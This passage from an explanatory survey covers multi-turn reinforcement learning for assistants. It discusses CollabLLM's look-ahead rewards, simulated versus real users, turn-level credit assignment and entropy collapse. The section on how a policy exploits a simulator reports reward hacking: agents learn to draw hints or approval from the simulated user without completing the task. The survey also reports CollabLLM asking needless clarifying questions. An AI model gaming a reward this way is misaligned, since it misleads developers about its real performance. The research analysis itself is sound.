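Simulating every conversation to its end would take a lot of computation, so Wu and colleagues stop after a window of *w* turns. With w = 0, the score covers the conversation only up to the candidate reply. With w = 1, it also covers the user's next message and the assistant's response. The window acts as a horizon, and a short one favours putting all the assistant's questions into one reply. For example, an assistant might need three facts before it can write a program. If it asks for them one at a time, a window of 2 ends before the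 program appears, but if it asks for all three at once, the program can arrive within the window.

Three samples also leave a lot of noise. If 60% of futures succeed, the average success over three of them has a typical error of 0.28. In the coding data, the chosen replies scored 0.49 on average and the rejected ones 0.21, a gap about as large as that error. Some of the gap must be luck, because the procedure chose replies for their high scores.

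A Q-value also depends on which assistant continues the conversation. To generate training data in advance, Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o play the assistant. The scores therefore measured how useful a question was to GPT-4o, which might make better use of the user's answer than an 8-billion-parameter model would. In later training, the model being trained played the assistant.

### From scores to training

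Wu and colleagues trained with two methods, one of which was PPO, with the look-ahead score as the reward for each reply. The score already accounts for the next few turns, so the algorithm can treat each reply as a separate problem.

The other method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), learns from pairs of replies to the same transcript. If a⁺ is the reply with the higher score and a⁻ the one with the lower score, DPO minimises

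−log σ( β [ log (π(a⁺ | s) / π₀(a⁺ | s)) − log (π(a⁻ | s) / π₀(a⁻ | s)) ] )

Here π₀ is a fixed reference copy of the model, σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly training keeps the model close to that copy. The loss falls as the better reply becomes more likely, and the worse one less likely, relative to the reference copy. DPO uses only the order of the two scores, so a pair whose scores differ because of a lucky simulation counts as much as a pair in which only one reply led to a working program.

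The researchers generated 500 conversations of about five turns each for every task. At each turn, they kept the highest-scoring reply, added the simulated user's response and continued from there. They used these stored conversations for offline DPO, then ran online DPO from the resulting model, generating new continuations as the model changed.

### Better results with simulated users

The tests used 100 articles, 600 coding problems and 200 difficult maths problems. Wu and colleagues tested both the original Llama model and a version prompted to ask clarifying questions. BLEU measures how closely the wording of a draft matches the target article. The last two columns show averages across the three tasks.

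| Version | Articles (BLEU) | Code (% passed) | Maths (% correct) | Tokens per conversation | Interactivity (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 32.2 | 9.3 | 11.0 | 2,490 | 37 |
| Original model, told to ask | 35.0 | 11.0 | 12.5 | 2,200 | 47 |
| CollabLLM, PPO | 38.5 | 14.0 | 13.0 | 1,980 | 57 |
| CollabLLM, offline DPO | 36.4 | 12.3 | 15.5 | 1,970 | 60 |
| CollabLLM, online DPO | 36.8 | 13.0 | 16.5 | 1,890 | 68 |

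Wu and colleagues report that online DPO improved task performance by an average of 18.5% over the model told to ask questions. In absolute terms, the gains were 1.8 BLEU points, 2 percentage points in code and 4 in maths. The maths gain amounts to eight more correct answers out of 200, so it could be partly luck. Interactivity rose by 46.3%, but training had rewarded it directly. Conversations also became shorter, which is more surprising because questions add text. Apparently the questions prevented more text than they added, because the model wrote fewer long drafts based on wrong guesses.

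On the article task, Wu and colleagues compared look-ahead windows of 1, 2 and 3 turns with three rewards that did not look ahead: a judge's rating of how helpful the reply was, task success alone, and the full score with w = 0. Looking ahead gave better articles, shorter conversations and more interactivity than any of them. The comparison with w = 0 is the most useful because both rewards include interactivity and differ only in whether they look ahead. Wider windows generally did better, and they chose 2 as a compromise between results and computation.

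One of the paper's coding examples shows why the rewards conflict. A user asks for a function that tokenises a text file (here, splits it into words). The ordinary model writes the function immediately and, without asking, also converts the text to lower case and removes punctuation and common words such as "the". The simulated user later objects, but the final program is still wrong. CollabLLM first asks which tokeniser the user wants and how the program should handle errors, and its final program passes every test.

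The helpfulness rating is higher for the immediate program because it looks more complete. On task success alone, both replies score zero, since one contains a wrong program and the other contains none. The full score without look-ahead is slightly higher for the questions because they are short and engaging. With look-ahead, the questions' lead becomes much larger, especially with a window of 2 or 3, because the score then includes the correct program.

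### A study with 201 writers

The researchers then tested CollabLLM with 201 workers recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each worker wrote a blog post, a personal statement or a piece of creative writing with the original model, the same model told to ask questions, or CollabLLM, without knowing which one they were using.

Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with CollabLLM, and people spent 10.4% less time than with the original model. They spent 15.6% less time than with the model told to ask questions, which often asked unnecessary ones. About 57% of CollabLLM's users rated their document very good, compared with 39% of the original model's users. Ratings of the original model fell between the sixth and ninth turns, while CollabLLM's rose as the conversation went on.

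This is better evidence than the simulated tests, because people in other studies have not always noticed gains made with simulated users. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026), people judged an assistant trained with a role-playing simulator against its untrained version, and the trained assistant won only 51% of the comparisons.

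However, the writing task suited an assistant that asks questions. Participants first made notes on what they wanted to write, but were told not to paste them all into the chat at once, and they had to complete at least eight exchanges. Someone who arrives with a complete request and wants one good answer might have been less pleased with CollabLLM.

### Questions nobody needed

Wu and colleagues measured this drawback in the test with questions about short stories. They used a version of CollabLLM trained only on coding, so the test also showed whether the tendency to ask questions carried over to a new task.

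| Model | Asked when the question was ambiguous | Answered directly when it was clear |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.4% | 95.6% |
| Original Llama model | 16.3% | 90.4% |
| CollabLLM | 52.8% | 72.3% |

CollabLLM caught many more ambiguities than the original model, but the share of clear questions that it did not answer directly almost tripled, from 9.6% to 27.7%. Overall, it makes the right choice more often than the original model only when more than about a third of questions are ambiguous. If half are ambiguous, CollabLLM is right 62.6% of the time and the original model 53.3%. If a tenth are, the figures are 70.4% and 83.0%. An assistant for expensive or irreversible tasks could justify asking more often than this suggests, because a wrong guess would do much more harm than an unnecessary question.

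Some participants in the writing study also complained that CollabLLM asked for information they had already given. The length penalty discourages this repetition only slightly. At the rate used for coding, an extra exchange of 60 tokens lowers the reward by 0.03, which a small rise in the interactivity score would offset.

The training conversations may partly explain the unnecessary questions. CollabLLM's simulator was designed to withhold information, so asking questions usually helped during training. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the same problem in the language model Beam. Some of Beam's customer service and personal assistant tasks required it to ask a simulated user for missing details, and it then began asking unnecessary questions in other conversations. Its developers added one penalty for unnecessary content, such as follow-up questions, and another for withholding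 content, for example by asking for clarification instead of answering. Both kinds of question became less common, although some of the questions it stopped asking could have been useful.

A reward for interactivity may also fail to distinguish a useful question from a merely friendly one. *Ask to Be Sure* (2026) gives the example of two replies to someone looking for a comedy film. They scored 0.9 and 0.8 on a measure like CollabLLM's, but differed much more in how much they reduced uncertainty about which film the person wanted. The paper proposes using that reduction as the reward. With DPO, the share of simulated conversations in which the assistant found the right item rose from 26.6% to 27.9% in one setting and from 30.0% to 31.6% in another. These gains are small, and the first is within the margin of error.

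The right reward also depends on the subject. *CollabSciReM* (2026) reports that a CollabLLM-style reward favoured concise replies in scientific conversations. The paper's alternative reward scored scientific rigour separately from conversational quality and efficiency. Experts found the resulting replies more novel and less prone to invented claims, but the alternative did worse than the CollabLLM-style reward on some tests, including one of maths problems.

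### Other ways to give each turn its credit

CollabLLM assigns credit to a reply by simulating several continuations of the conversation from it. With a window of two turns and three samples, each candidate reply requires up to six simulated turns. Other researchers have looked for methods that need fewer simulations or no numerical score.

Shani and colleagues compared whole conversations, which suits goals such as good teaching, where comparing two results is easier than scoring one. In their method, the Q-value of a reply is roughly the probability that their judge will prefer the finished conversation to another one by the same policy. A critic learns to estimate this probability for each turn. With the smaller of two models, the judge preferred the best version's teaching 72% of the time when comparing it with that of a model trained on single replies.

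They also tried look-ahead similar to CollabLLM's, continuing the conversation to the end from each of two candidate replies and having the judge compare the results. A model trained on these comparisons did no better than one trained on direct ratings of single replies, winning 48.5% of the time. The best whole-conversation method beat it 63% of the time. One explanation is that the continuations show how the old policy would follow up a reply, so they become outdated as training changes the policy.

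Online training addresses this objection by simulating new futures with the current model. CollabLLM's online DPO beat offline DPO on all three tasks, but by at most one point, and it also had more training. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how much outdated futures matter for CollabLLM.

Turn-PPO, by Li and colleagues, uses a critic that predicts the return before each reply. In the simplest case, a turn's credit is the change in this prediction. Suppose the critic first predicts 0.5. The assistant asks a useful question, and the prediction rises to 0.8. The assistant then asks for something the user has already said, and the prediction falls to 0.6. Finally, the assistant completes the task and receives a reward of 1. The three turns get credits of +0.3, −0.2 and +0.4, whereas GRPO would give them all the same credit.

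In the box-pushing puzzle, this raised the larger model's average reward to 3.74, from 2.90 with a critic that works token by token. In the web shop, the gains were at most 0.03. GRPO training collapsed in three of the five set-ups. The method depends on a critic that can predict the outcome from the transcript, which is harder when the outcome depends on how a person reacts.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Turn-wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction*, derive the credit from the final outcome without simulating extra futures. Their method, ITPO, trains a second language model, φ, alongside the assistant. The score of turn k adds up, over the tokens in the reply, how much more likely φ makes each token than a fixed reference model does:

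Rₖ = Σ β log ( π_φ(token) / π_ref(token) )

Training adjusts φ until the sum of the turn scores predicts how well the conversation ended. Turns typical of successful conversations then tend to get high scores. In the version that did best overall, the method converts the scores into shares of the final reward. A setting controls how unequal the shares are. When it is 1, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become shares of about 67%, 24% and 9%. If the final reward is 0.8, the turns receive 0.53, 0.20 and 0.07. If the final reward is 0, every turn receives 0, so the rewards don't show which turn caused the failure.

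The tests used simulated users in maths tutoring, article writing and medical consultations. With GRPO, splitting the reward this way raised maths accuracy from 26.4% to 31.1%, article scores from 39.3 to 42.8 and correct diagnoses from 66.4% to 71.7%. The researchers asked three experts to pick the best and worst turn in each of 32 conversations. The learned scores matched 48 of the 64 choices, compared with about 16 by chance. Gemini 3.0 Pro, a much larger model, matched 58, but using such a model throughout training would be slow and expensive.

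ITPO still needs complete conversations to learn from, and its scores reflect correlation. If users who already know what they want tend to get both good results and short replies, ITPO may credit the short replies for results they did not cause. CollabLLM is less prone to this error because it compares different replies to the same user at the same point in the conversation.

Jiang and colleagues train single replies on Q-values learned from logged conversations. They ran four rounds of deployment and retraining, each with 400 negotiations between language models. On new negotiations, their method had the highest return in five of the six games. In one game about dividing items, its return was 0.70, compared with 0.58 for myopic training. In haggling over the price of second-hand goods, the returns were 0.55 and 0.54, so looking ahead made little difference.

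In several games, the trained negotiators learned to ask about the other side's priorities and propose a complete deal earlier. The discount factor of 0.9 per turn rewarded this speed, but the deals also improved.

Learning from logs works only if the deployed assistant sometimes succeeds. Jiang and colleagues suggest collecting data with a more varied policy to get reliable Q-values for kinds of reply the assistant seldom gives, for example by prompting the model to randomly vary its tone or reply length. The training would then have to correct for the data coming from a different policy, as YouTube's recommender did.

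## Simulated users compared with 451 real ones

CollabLLM learned from conversations in which another language model played the user, much as Levin, Pieraccini and Eckert's air-travel system had learned from a simulated caller. In a Markov decision process, the user simulator serves as the transition function, which determines how likely each possible answer from the user is. It often also supplies the reward by rating the conversation.

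Schatzmann, Weilhammer and colleagues (2006), in *A survey of statistical user simulation techniques*, explained why developers use simulated users in place of real ones. Collections of recorded dialogues were far too small to cover every possible state and strategy, and the best strategy might not appear in them. A simulator can produce any number of dialogues and respond to strategies that nobody has tried.

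Training now uses far more conversations than volunteers could provide. *LOGIGEN* (2026), which describes a way to generate practice tasks for customer-service systems, reports a training run of 1,000 steps, each with 64 tasks and 8 attempts per task. That makes 512,000 conversations of up to 50 turns. Only a simulator can also go back and try several versions of the same conversation. If a user might answer each reply in three ways, five turns can produce 3⁵ = 243 versions.

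Schatzmann and colleagues wanted simulated users to differ from one another as real ones do, but each to keep the same patience and expertise throughout a conversation. Language models told to play users tend to vary too little. Suh and colleagues point out that the models' predictable answers make the transition function almost deterministic, whereas real people rephrase things confusingly, skip steps and get frustrated.

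### The same tasks for people and simulators

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared simulated users with real ones using tau-bench, a test in which a language model works as a customer-service agent for an airline or a shop. The agent can look up and change records, and must follow company rules. The customer, normally another language model, has a written goal, such as booking a one-way flight from New York to Seattle. At the end, a program gives a reward of 1 if the database is in the expected state and 0 otherwise.

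The researchers replaced the simulated customer with 451 American adults recruited online. Three different people attempted each of 165 tasks, which gave 495 conversations. The researchers then had 31 simulators do the same tasks with the same agent, GPT-5.2.

They compared four kinds of behaviour: how customers phrase their messages, how much information they give at once, how they express doubt and ask questions, and how they react when something goes wrong. Each consists of several simple counts, such as the share of messages containing a polite word. If a simulator's figure is M and the human figure is H, their similarity is

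200 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

Identical figures score 100. The last column of this table applies the formula to some of the results for GPT-4o:

| Customer's messages that | People | GPT-4o | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| have three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% | 7 |
| contain a polite word | 15.3% | 49.0% | 48 |
| express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% | 67 |
| switch to another approach | 8.4% | 19.1% | 61 |

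A fifth score measures whether the agent succeeds as often with the simulator as with people on tasks of similar difficulty. A sixth measures whether the simulator rates conversations as people do. The User-Sim Index is the average of all six. People compared with other people scored 92.7, and the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. Generally better models were not reliably better at playing customers.

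In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name, a postcode and, if possible, the order number, the human participant typed only "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o gave the same facts in full sentences and said it didn't remember the order number. The person needed eight turns and GPT-4o needed three. In another task, the agent brought up the wrong booking. The person wrote "Wrong reservation" twice, while GPT-4o apologised and told the agent to add three bags to a booking that didn't match the trip.

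### How much easier the simulators made the tasks

The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators. Zhou and colleagues conclude that most simulators create an "easy mode" by volunteering information and cooperating when the agent makes mistakes. But the agent did worse with four simulators trained specifically to imitate people than it did with real people. The researchers attribute this to the simulators' difficulty in following complex instructions, not to greater realism.

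Some of the gap may come from the role-playing. A participant who forgets one condition of the written goal will leave the database in the wrong state, even if the agent does everything the participant asks. Language models may follow a script more closely. The researchers used GPT-5 to discard badly played conversations, which should limit the problem. Real customers have no script to follow, so the agent might do better than 63.6% with them.

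*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on tau-bench's shopping tasks. The agent did better with simulators than with people on moderately difficult tasks, but worse on hard ones. Its success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which language model played the customer. Simulators were the worst substitutes for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English, so developers who test only with simulators will know least about how well an agent serves these customers.

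More recent models seem to widen the gap, though a better agent may explain part of it. Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) report in *MIMESIS* that GPT-5.5, as the agent, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and 82.4% to 84.4% of the time when one of three leading models played the customer. The figure for people is exactly the same as the one Zhou and colleagues measured with GPT-5.2 as the agent, so it may come from those conversations rather than from new ones with GPT-5.5.

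### Ratings and rewards

Participants also rated their conversations, and GPT-5.1 rated the same ones. On a three-point scale for how human the agent seemed, GPT-5.1 scored it 1.11 points higher than people did, and its overall scores were higher by 18% of the scale. GPT-5.1 was slightly stricter than people about whether the agent had completed the task, although the paper's summary describes simulated feedback as "uniformly more positive".

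Generous ratings from a simulator don't necessarily harm training. If the simulator adds the same bonus to every conversation, the policy gradient's baseline subtracts it. Training suffers when the ratings fail to separate the conversations people liked from the ones they disliked, and the difference between average simulated and real ratings doesn't show whether that happened.

The rule-based reward didn't separate the conversations people considered successful from the rest. People considered 70.6% of the conversations with reward 0 successful, and at most 67% of those with reward 1. Their ratings of efficiency, smoothness and overall performance were almost the same in both groups. One reason is that the reward doesn't distinguish a completed task from a correct refusal. When the agent had explained that company rules didn't allow the request, the reward was usually 1.

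The customers' judgements aren't necessarily more accurate than the reward, because customers can't see the database and may leave happy even though the agent has charged the wrong card. Tau-bench also has known errors in its tasks and rewards. The two measures record different things, as NJFun's completion reward and its callers' ratings did, so training on the reward alone gives little reason to expect happier customers.

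### Which simulators produce better assistants

Suh and colleagues tested whether an unrealistic simulator could still be good enough to train with. They trained copies of the same 3-billion-parameter assistant with GRPO, changing only the simulator. Each simulator was given the user's goal, which the assistant had to infer over at most five turns. Two other language models scored the whole conversation.

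Three of the simulators used a 14-billion-parameter model prompted to play a user. The basic version used CollabLLM's instructions. Another started from a real user's opening message, and a third also had a randomly chosen personality, such as an impatient one. The fourth was the same model fine-tuned on the user's side of about 269,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats between people and OpenAI's models.

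The researchers tested the assistants on WildBench, a set of 1,024 other WildChat conversations. Each assistant wrote the last reply, and three language models judged it against a checklist for that conversation.

| Simulator used in training | Win rate against the untrained assistant | Checklist items satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 51.1% |
| Basic role-play | 55.4% | 53.6% |
| Role-play with real opening messages | 59.9% | 56.6% |
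| Role-play with real openings and personalities | 61.3% | 57.7% |
| Fine-tuned on real users' messages | 68.4% | 61.5% |

The fine-tuned simulator's advantage over basic role-play was largest in creative writing, at 12.9 percentage points on the checklist. In maths and coding the difference was not significant, probably because success there depends more on solving the problem than on dealing with the user. Using a larger model for role-play did not significantly improve results, but fine-tuning a larger simulator, with 32 billion parameters, raised the win rate to 75.0%.

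WildBench may favour the fine-tuned simulator because both draw on WildChat, so the study with 283 people is a better test. Each person worked on a piece of writing with two assistants side by side and chose the better reply at every turn. The assistant trained with basic role-play did no better than the untrained one (the 51% figure above). The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 58.1% of comparisons with the untrained assistant and 57.3% of those with the role-play assistant.

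However, people never compared it with assistants trained on the two better role-playing versions. The fine-tuned simulator also started from real opening messages, which improved results on WildBench even without fine-tuning. Fine-tuning may therefore explain only part of the 57.3%. Role-play can still be useful. CollabLLM pleased its human users after training with a similar simulator, though it used a different reward and a larger assistant.

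### How a policy exploits a simulator

A simulator's errors don't average out during training, because the policy shifts towards replies that work better with the simulator than with people. Suppose a service agent can ask for the details of a request all at once or one by one. Asking one by one gets complete details 80% of the time, both from people and from the simulator. Asking for everything at once works 95% of the time with the simulator, which tends to answer in full paragraphs, but only 40% of the time with people. Training with the simulator therefore teaches the agent to ask for everything at once, and it succeeds with people half as often as it would by asking one by one.

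*LOGIGEN* reports this kind of failure. The researchers trained the same agent twice with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the customer, changing only the simulator's temperature, which controls how random its wording is. The agent with the more predictable customer earned more reward during training. But when GPT-4.1 played the customer, that agent's score on retail tasks peaked after 600 to 700 steps and then fell sharply. The agent trained with the more varied customer held steady or improved, and eventually overtook it. The score of the agent trained with the predictable customer never fell when DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer, so a developer who tested only with the training simulator would have missed the problem.

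The reward in this experiment depended on the database, so praise from the simulator couldn't raise it. The agent must have exploited the transition function instead. The paper suggests that it learned phrasings that drew extra hints or favourable answers from DeepSeek-V3.2, but the evidence is the pattern of scores, not a count of such phrasings.

When the simulator also gives the reward, the policy can exploit the reward too. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) warns that simulators tend to agree with an assistant's errors, so the assistant may learn to win approval without completing the task.

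Suh and colleagues found a milder form of the problem by pairing each assistant with simulators it had not trained with. Training with basic role-play raised an assistant's score from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100 with that simulator, but only from 60.9 to 72.9 with the fine-tuned one, and people noticed no improvement. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator gained at least 20 points with either simulator. Testing with an unfamiliar simulator is therefore an inexpensive way to check for the problem, though a language model is still playing the user.

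### Do the remedies work?

The easiest remedy is to tell the simulator to be more difficult. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration after errors. On 50 tasks, the share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human 11%. But the share expressing uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the human 6%, and the User-Sim Index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

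Better evidence supports training simulators on real messages, but the messages have to suit the task. In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) compared 24 simulators with real WildChat users, using 5,000 coding and 5,000 writing conversations. A language model described how the user behaved in each real conversation and in a simulated one with the same goal. The researchers sorted the descriptions into 500 clusters and compared how often real and simulated users fell into each. This checks for variety, which comparing averages can miss.

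The distance measure is 0 for identical distributions. Two groups of real users were 0.028 apart in coding and 0.020 apart in writing, while the closest simulators were 0.246 from real users in coding and 0.411 in writing. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the closest in coding, sent fewer terse or commanding messages than real users did, and more greetings and thanks.

UserLM-8b, which was trained on WildChat users' messages, wrote most like real users. This result probably overstates the resemblance, since the test conversations also came from WildChat. On the customer-service tasks, Zhou and colleagues gave it a User-Sim Index of 62.0, lower than the scores of most general-purpose models that had simply been told to play a customer.

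Newer trained simulators do better at customer service. *OdysSim* (2026) reports one whose reactions to the agent scored 93.2 for similarity to people's reactions. People compared with one another scored 93.5. Phan and colleagues trained their simulator, MIMESIS, on human conversations, on people's own explanations of why they wrote each message, and on 13 awkward habits, such as changing the requirements halfway through. They then trained one agent with MIMESIS as the user and another with GPT-5.5, and tested both with nine simulators that neither agent had trained with. The MIMESIS-trained agent did better with all nine, averaging 29.5 against 26.1, so it probably hadn't just learned the quirks of one simulator. But Phan and colleagues did not test the agents with people, who may differ from all nine simulators.

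A policy can still exploit a trained simulator by steering conversations away from the simulator's training data. Suh and colleagues suggest starting from the middle of a real conversation and simulating only a few turns, so that errors have less time to build up. With so few turns, however, the assistant may not learn to ask questions that help later in the conversation.

Training the simulator can also lead to reward hacking. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) describes rewarding a simulator for messages that a classifier could not tell from real users' messages. When the researchers trained the classifier only once, the simulator became less natural than it was without the reward. Retraining the classifier alongside the simulator prevented this.

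Mehri and colleagues also tested mixtures, choosing one of two simulators at random for each conversation. In coding, mixing Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 gave a distance of 0.226 from real users, compared with 0.246 for the better of the two alone. Mixing similar simulators didn't help. Adding Claude Haiku 4.5 to a Gemma model increased the distance from 0.297 to 0.346. The best mixture in coding was still eight times as far from real users as another group of real users was. They did not train an assistant on any of the mixtures.

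Occasional tests with people are the most direct check. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly with simulators, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds. Suh and colleagues needed a test with people to find that nobody noticed the 20 points their role-play assistant had gained in simulation. But small tests can miss small effects. Even with at least 450 choices for each pair of assistants, the win rates in that study had a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. Telling a true win rate of 52% from 50% would take about 2,400 independent choices.

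A check after training can stop a developer from releasing a bad assistant, but it doesn't give the policy anything to learn from. For that, the developer has to retrain the simulator on new human conversations, which Suh and colleagues propose but haven't tested, or train the policy on live users, as Cursor does with its coding assistant.

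## Training runs in which the system stopped exploring

Whether the users are simulated or real, a policy can learn only from the replies it tries. Training often makes those replies less varied, which is called *exploration decay*. Researchers usually track it by measuring policy entropy, and call a sharp early fall *entropy collapse*.

### Entropy with two actions

The entropy of a policy in state s is

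H(s) = −Σ π(a | s) ln π(a | s)

where the sum runs over all the actions open to the system. Because the formula uses natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Entropy is highest when every action is equally likely, and it is 0 when the policy always picks the same one.

Suppose the travel assistant can either answer at once or ask which Portland the traveller means:

| Chance of asking | Entropy (nats) | Batches of eight attempts with no question | Three questions in a row |
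|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.4% | 1 conversation in 8 |
| 20% | 0.50 | 17% | 1 in 125 |
| 5% | 0.20 | 66% | 1 in 8,000 |
| 1% | 0.06 | 92% | 1 in 1,000,000 |

When the system asks a question only 5% of the time, two thirds of batches contain no question to learn from. A strategy that needs three questions in a row hardly ever occurs, so training has almost no chance to reinforce it, even if it works.

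For language models, researchers usually calculate the entropy at each token and average it over whole replies, as *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) describes. This average is a poor measure of how much any single decision varies. Suppose the first token of a 150-token reply decides, at even odds, between asking a question and answering, and every later token is certain. The average entropy is 0.69/150, or about 0.005, even though the assistant asks half the time. An assistant that never asks but words its answers in many different ways would have a much higher average.

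*ENVS* (2026), a study of agents that operate graphical interfaces, measured how much an agent's actions varied by sampling eight actions in each of 54 situations and counting how often they differed. An agent trained with ARPO, an online reinforcement learning method, varied its actions less than the model it started from.

### Why the alternatives disappear

In the earlier example with no discounting, asking has an expected return of 2.0 and answering 1.6. Suppose a batch contains four attempts at each. Because bookings succeed or fail partly by luck, answering has the higher average return in about 17% of such batches, and the policy gradient then makes asking less likely. Most batches have the opposite effect, but a few unlucky ones early in training can make questions rare.

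Recovery is slow once the system rarely asks questions. If p is the chance of asking, the average gradient in favour of asking is p(1 − p) times the difference in return. With a difference of 0.4, that is 0.1 when p is 50% but only 0.019 when p is 5%. A batch without questions doesn't raise the chance of asking, because training compares the answers only with one another and their effects on that chance cancel out. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) describes a general pattern in which, without entropy control, low entropy limits the size of the gradient and so stalls learning.

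The assistant can also stop asking questions because it has not yet learned to use the answers. Suppose a question at first leads to a correct booking only 60% of the time. Asking then returns 0.2 + 0.6 × 2 = 1.4, less than the 1.6 from answering at once, so training makes the assistant ask less often. It gets less and less practice in using what travellers tell it, and may never reach the 90% success rate that would make asking the better choice.

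Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) showed in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* that entropy falls when actions that are already likely have above-average returns, and rises when rare actions do better. In their experiments, likely actions mostly did better throughout training, so entropy kept falling. Online policy gradients can raise entropy without an explicit bonus, although *ENVS* states that they cannot. For example, if an assistant asks questions 5% of the time and they succeed, training may raise that rate to 10%, which increases entropy from 0.20 to 0.33.

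Cui and colleagues also found a simple relation between entropy H and performance R in runs where nobody intervened to control entropy:

R = −a eᴴ + b

The constants a and b are fitted to the data. On this account, performance rises as entropy falls and the model's outputs become less varied, up to a ceiling of b − a when entropy reaches 0. A model whose entropy falls from 0.69 nats to 0.20 has made 78% of the gain available between 0.69 and 0, whatever the values of a and b.

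Later work gives reasons to doubt that the formula is a causal law. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) compared several training methods on maths problems. One of them, GTPO, drove entropy close to zero early in training, yet its 7-billion-parameter model solved 71.0% of the problems in one test, compared with 77.2% for the best method. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) cites research in which deliberately minimising entropy improved results.

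*On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025) reports that a model trained on maths with GRPO had lost most of its entropy after about 175 steps, and that its test score levelled off at about the same time. A model trained with a method that kept entropy stable continued to improve. The timing suggests that losing variety can hold back learning, even if higher entropy does not reliably mean a better model.

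### Randomness by schedule and randomness left over

Designers can also set the amount of exploration directly. One standard rule picks a random action with probability ε (epsilon) and the action with the highest estimated value otherwise. The designer starts with a high ε and lowers it during training. With two actions and an ε of 0.1, the assistant asks at least 5% of the time, even when it estimates that asking is worse. NJFun followed a simpler schedule, with random choices during training and none afterwards.

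An exploration schedule can end too early or waste conversations on clearly bad actions, but it guarantees a minimum amount of exploration, and the designer knows when that minimum will change. In most language model training, actions vary only because they are sampled from the policy's own probabilities. Training changes those probabilities to increase reward, and exploration fades as a by-product.

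Choosing tokens at random would usually produce nonsense, so developers of language models adjust the sampling temperature T. They divide the logarithm of each probability by T and rescale, which makes choices more even when T is above 1. At a temperature of 2, an assistant that normally asks a question 5% of the time asks one 19% of the time, and the share of batches without a question falls from 66% to 19%. *Distribution-Centric Policy Optimization Dominates Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off* (2026) gives a theorem that training on samples drawn at temperatures above 1 raises entropy relative to ordinary training, and that temperatures below 1 lower it.

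Raising the temperature is a crude control, however, because it makes the wording of every sentence more random as well as the decision to ask. The samples also no longer come from the policy's normal behaviour, so training may need the kind of off-policy correction that YouTube's recommender used.

### A search agent, a coding agent and the Echo Trap

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes training a 4-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching Wikipedia over several turns. The first version used GRPO without entropy control, and entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps. The model's attempts at a question became more alike, and so did their rewards. A group of attempts that all earn the same reward provides no learning signal in GRPO, so learning stalled, although the run did not crash or otherwise look broken.

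A coding agent with 14 billion parameters collapsed much faster. Its reward depended only on whether its changes to a program passed the tests. Its entropy fell from 0.42 to 0.03 in about 30 steps, and its outputs shrank to around four tokens. After several changes to the training, a later version ran stably for 146 steps but still did not learn. Verma concludes that the tasks were too hard for a model of that size, and preserving variety does not help if none of the attempts succeeds.

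These are a practitioner's logs of individual runs, mostly without repeats, so they show how collapse can happen but not how often. In *RAGEN*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found a similar failure across several simple tasks and called it the Echo Trap. They trained 0.5-billion-parameter models to choose between two slot machines, push boxes in the puzzle Sokoban and cross a slippery grid called Frozen Lake. At each training step, the model made 16 attempts from each of 8 starting positions, with at most 5 turns per attempt.

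At first, the models reasoned about the slot machines in many different ways. Later they repeated the same phrases, and performance often fell after its early gains. With PPO, variation in reward sometimes shrank long before the average reward dropped:

| Task | Variation in reward | Average reward | Gradient spikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slot machines | Lowest around step 70 | Peaks at step 120 | Step 170 |
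| Frozen Lake | Falls sharply at step 40 | Collapses at step 90 | Step 90 |
| Sokoban | Collapses near step 10 | Collapses near step 10 | Step 110 |

The models rarely recovered after a gradient spike, which is a sudden, very large update. On Frozen Lake, a developer watching only average reward would have had no warning for 50 steps. Verma reports another early sign in a search agent, whose number of turns became erratic about 15 steps before its reward fell.

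The RAGEN team delayed or prevented collapse by training on starting positions where the model's attempts earned different rewards. On Frozen Lake, dropping the quarter of starting positions with the least varied rewards extended stable PPO training from 100 steps to 140, and dropping half prevented collapse. GRPO benefited less. In conversation, this filter would favour requests that the assistant sometimes handles well and sometimes badly. If the assistant had already stopped asking questions, the filter could not make it start again.

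### When entropy surges instead of falling

Some RAGEN runs collapsed while entropy was rising or changing erratically. Other studies of tasks with many turns have found the same kind of instability.

In *EPO*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained agents on ScienceWorld and ALFWorld, two text-based simulations in which a task can take more than 30 turns. Agents received a reward of 1 or 0 only at the end of a task. With standard PPO, entropy swung up and down while reward stagnated. The researchers tried to encourage variety in early turns and discourage it in later ones, but entropy hardly changed in either. The same parameters produce every turn, so a change meant for early turns also affects later ones. A travel assistant could have the same problem, because its developers would want it to vary its questions at the start of a conversation but not to improvise when it charges the traveller's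 card.

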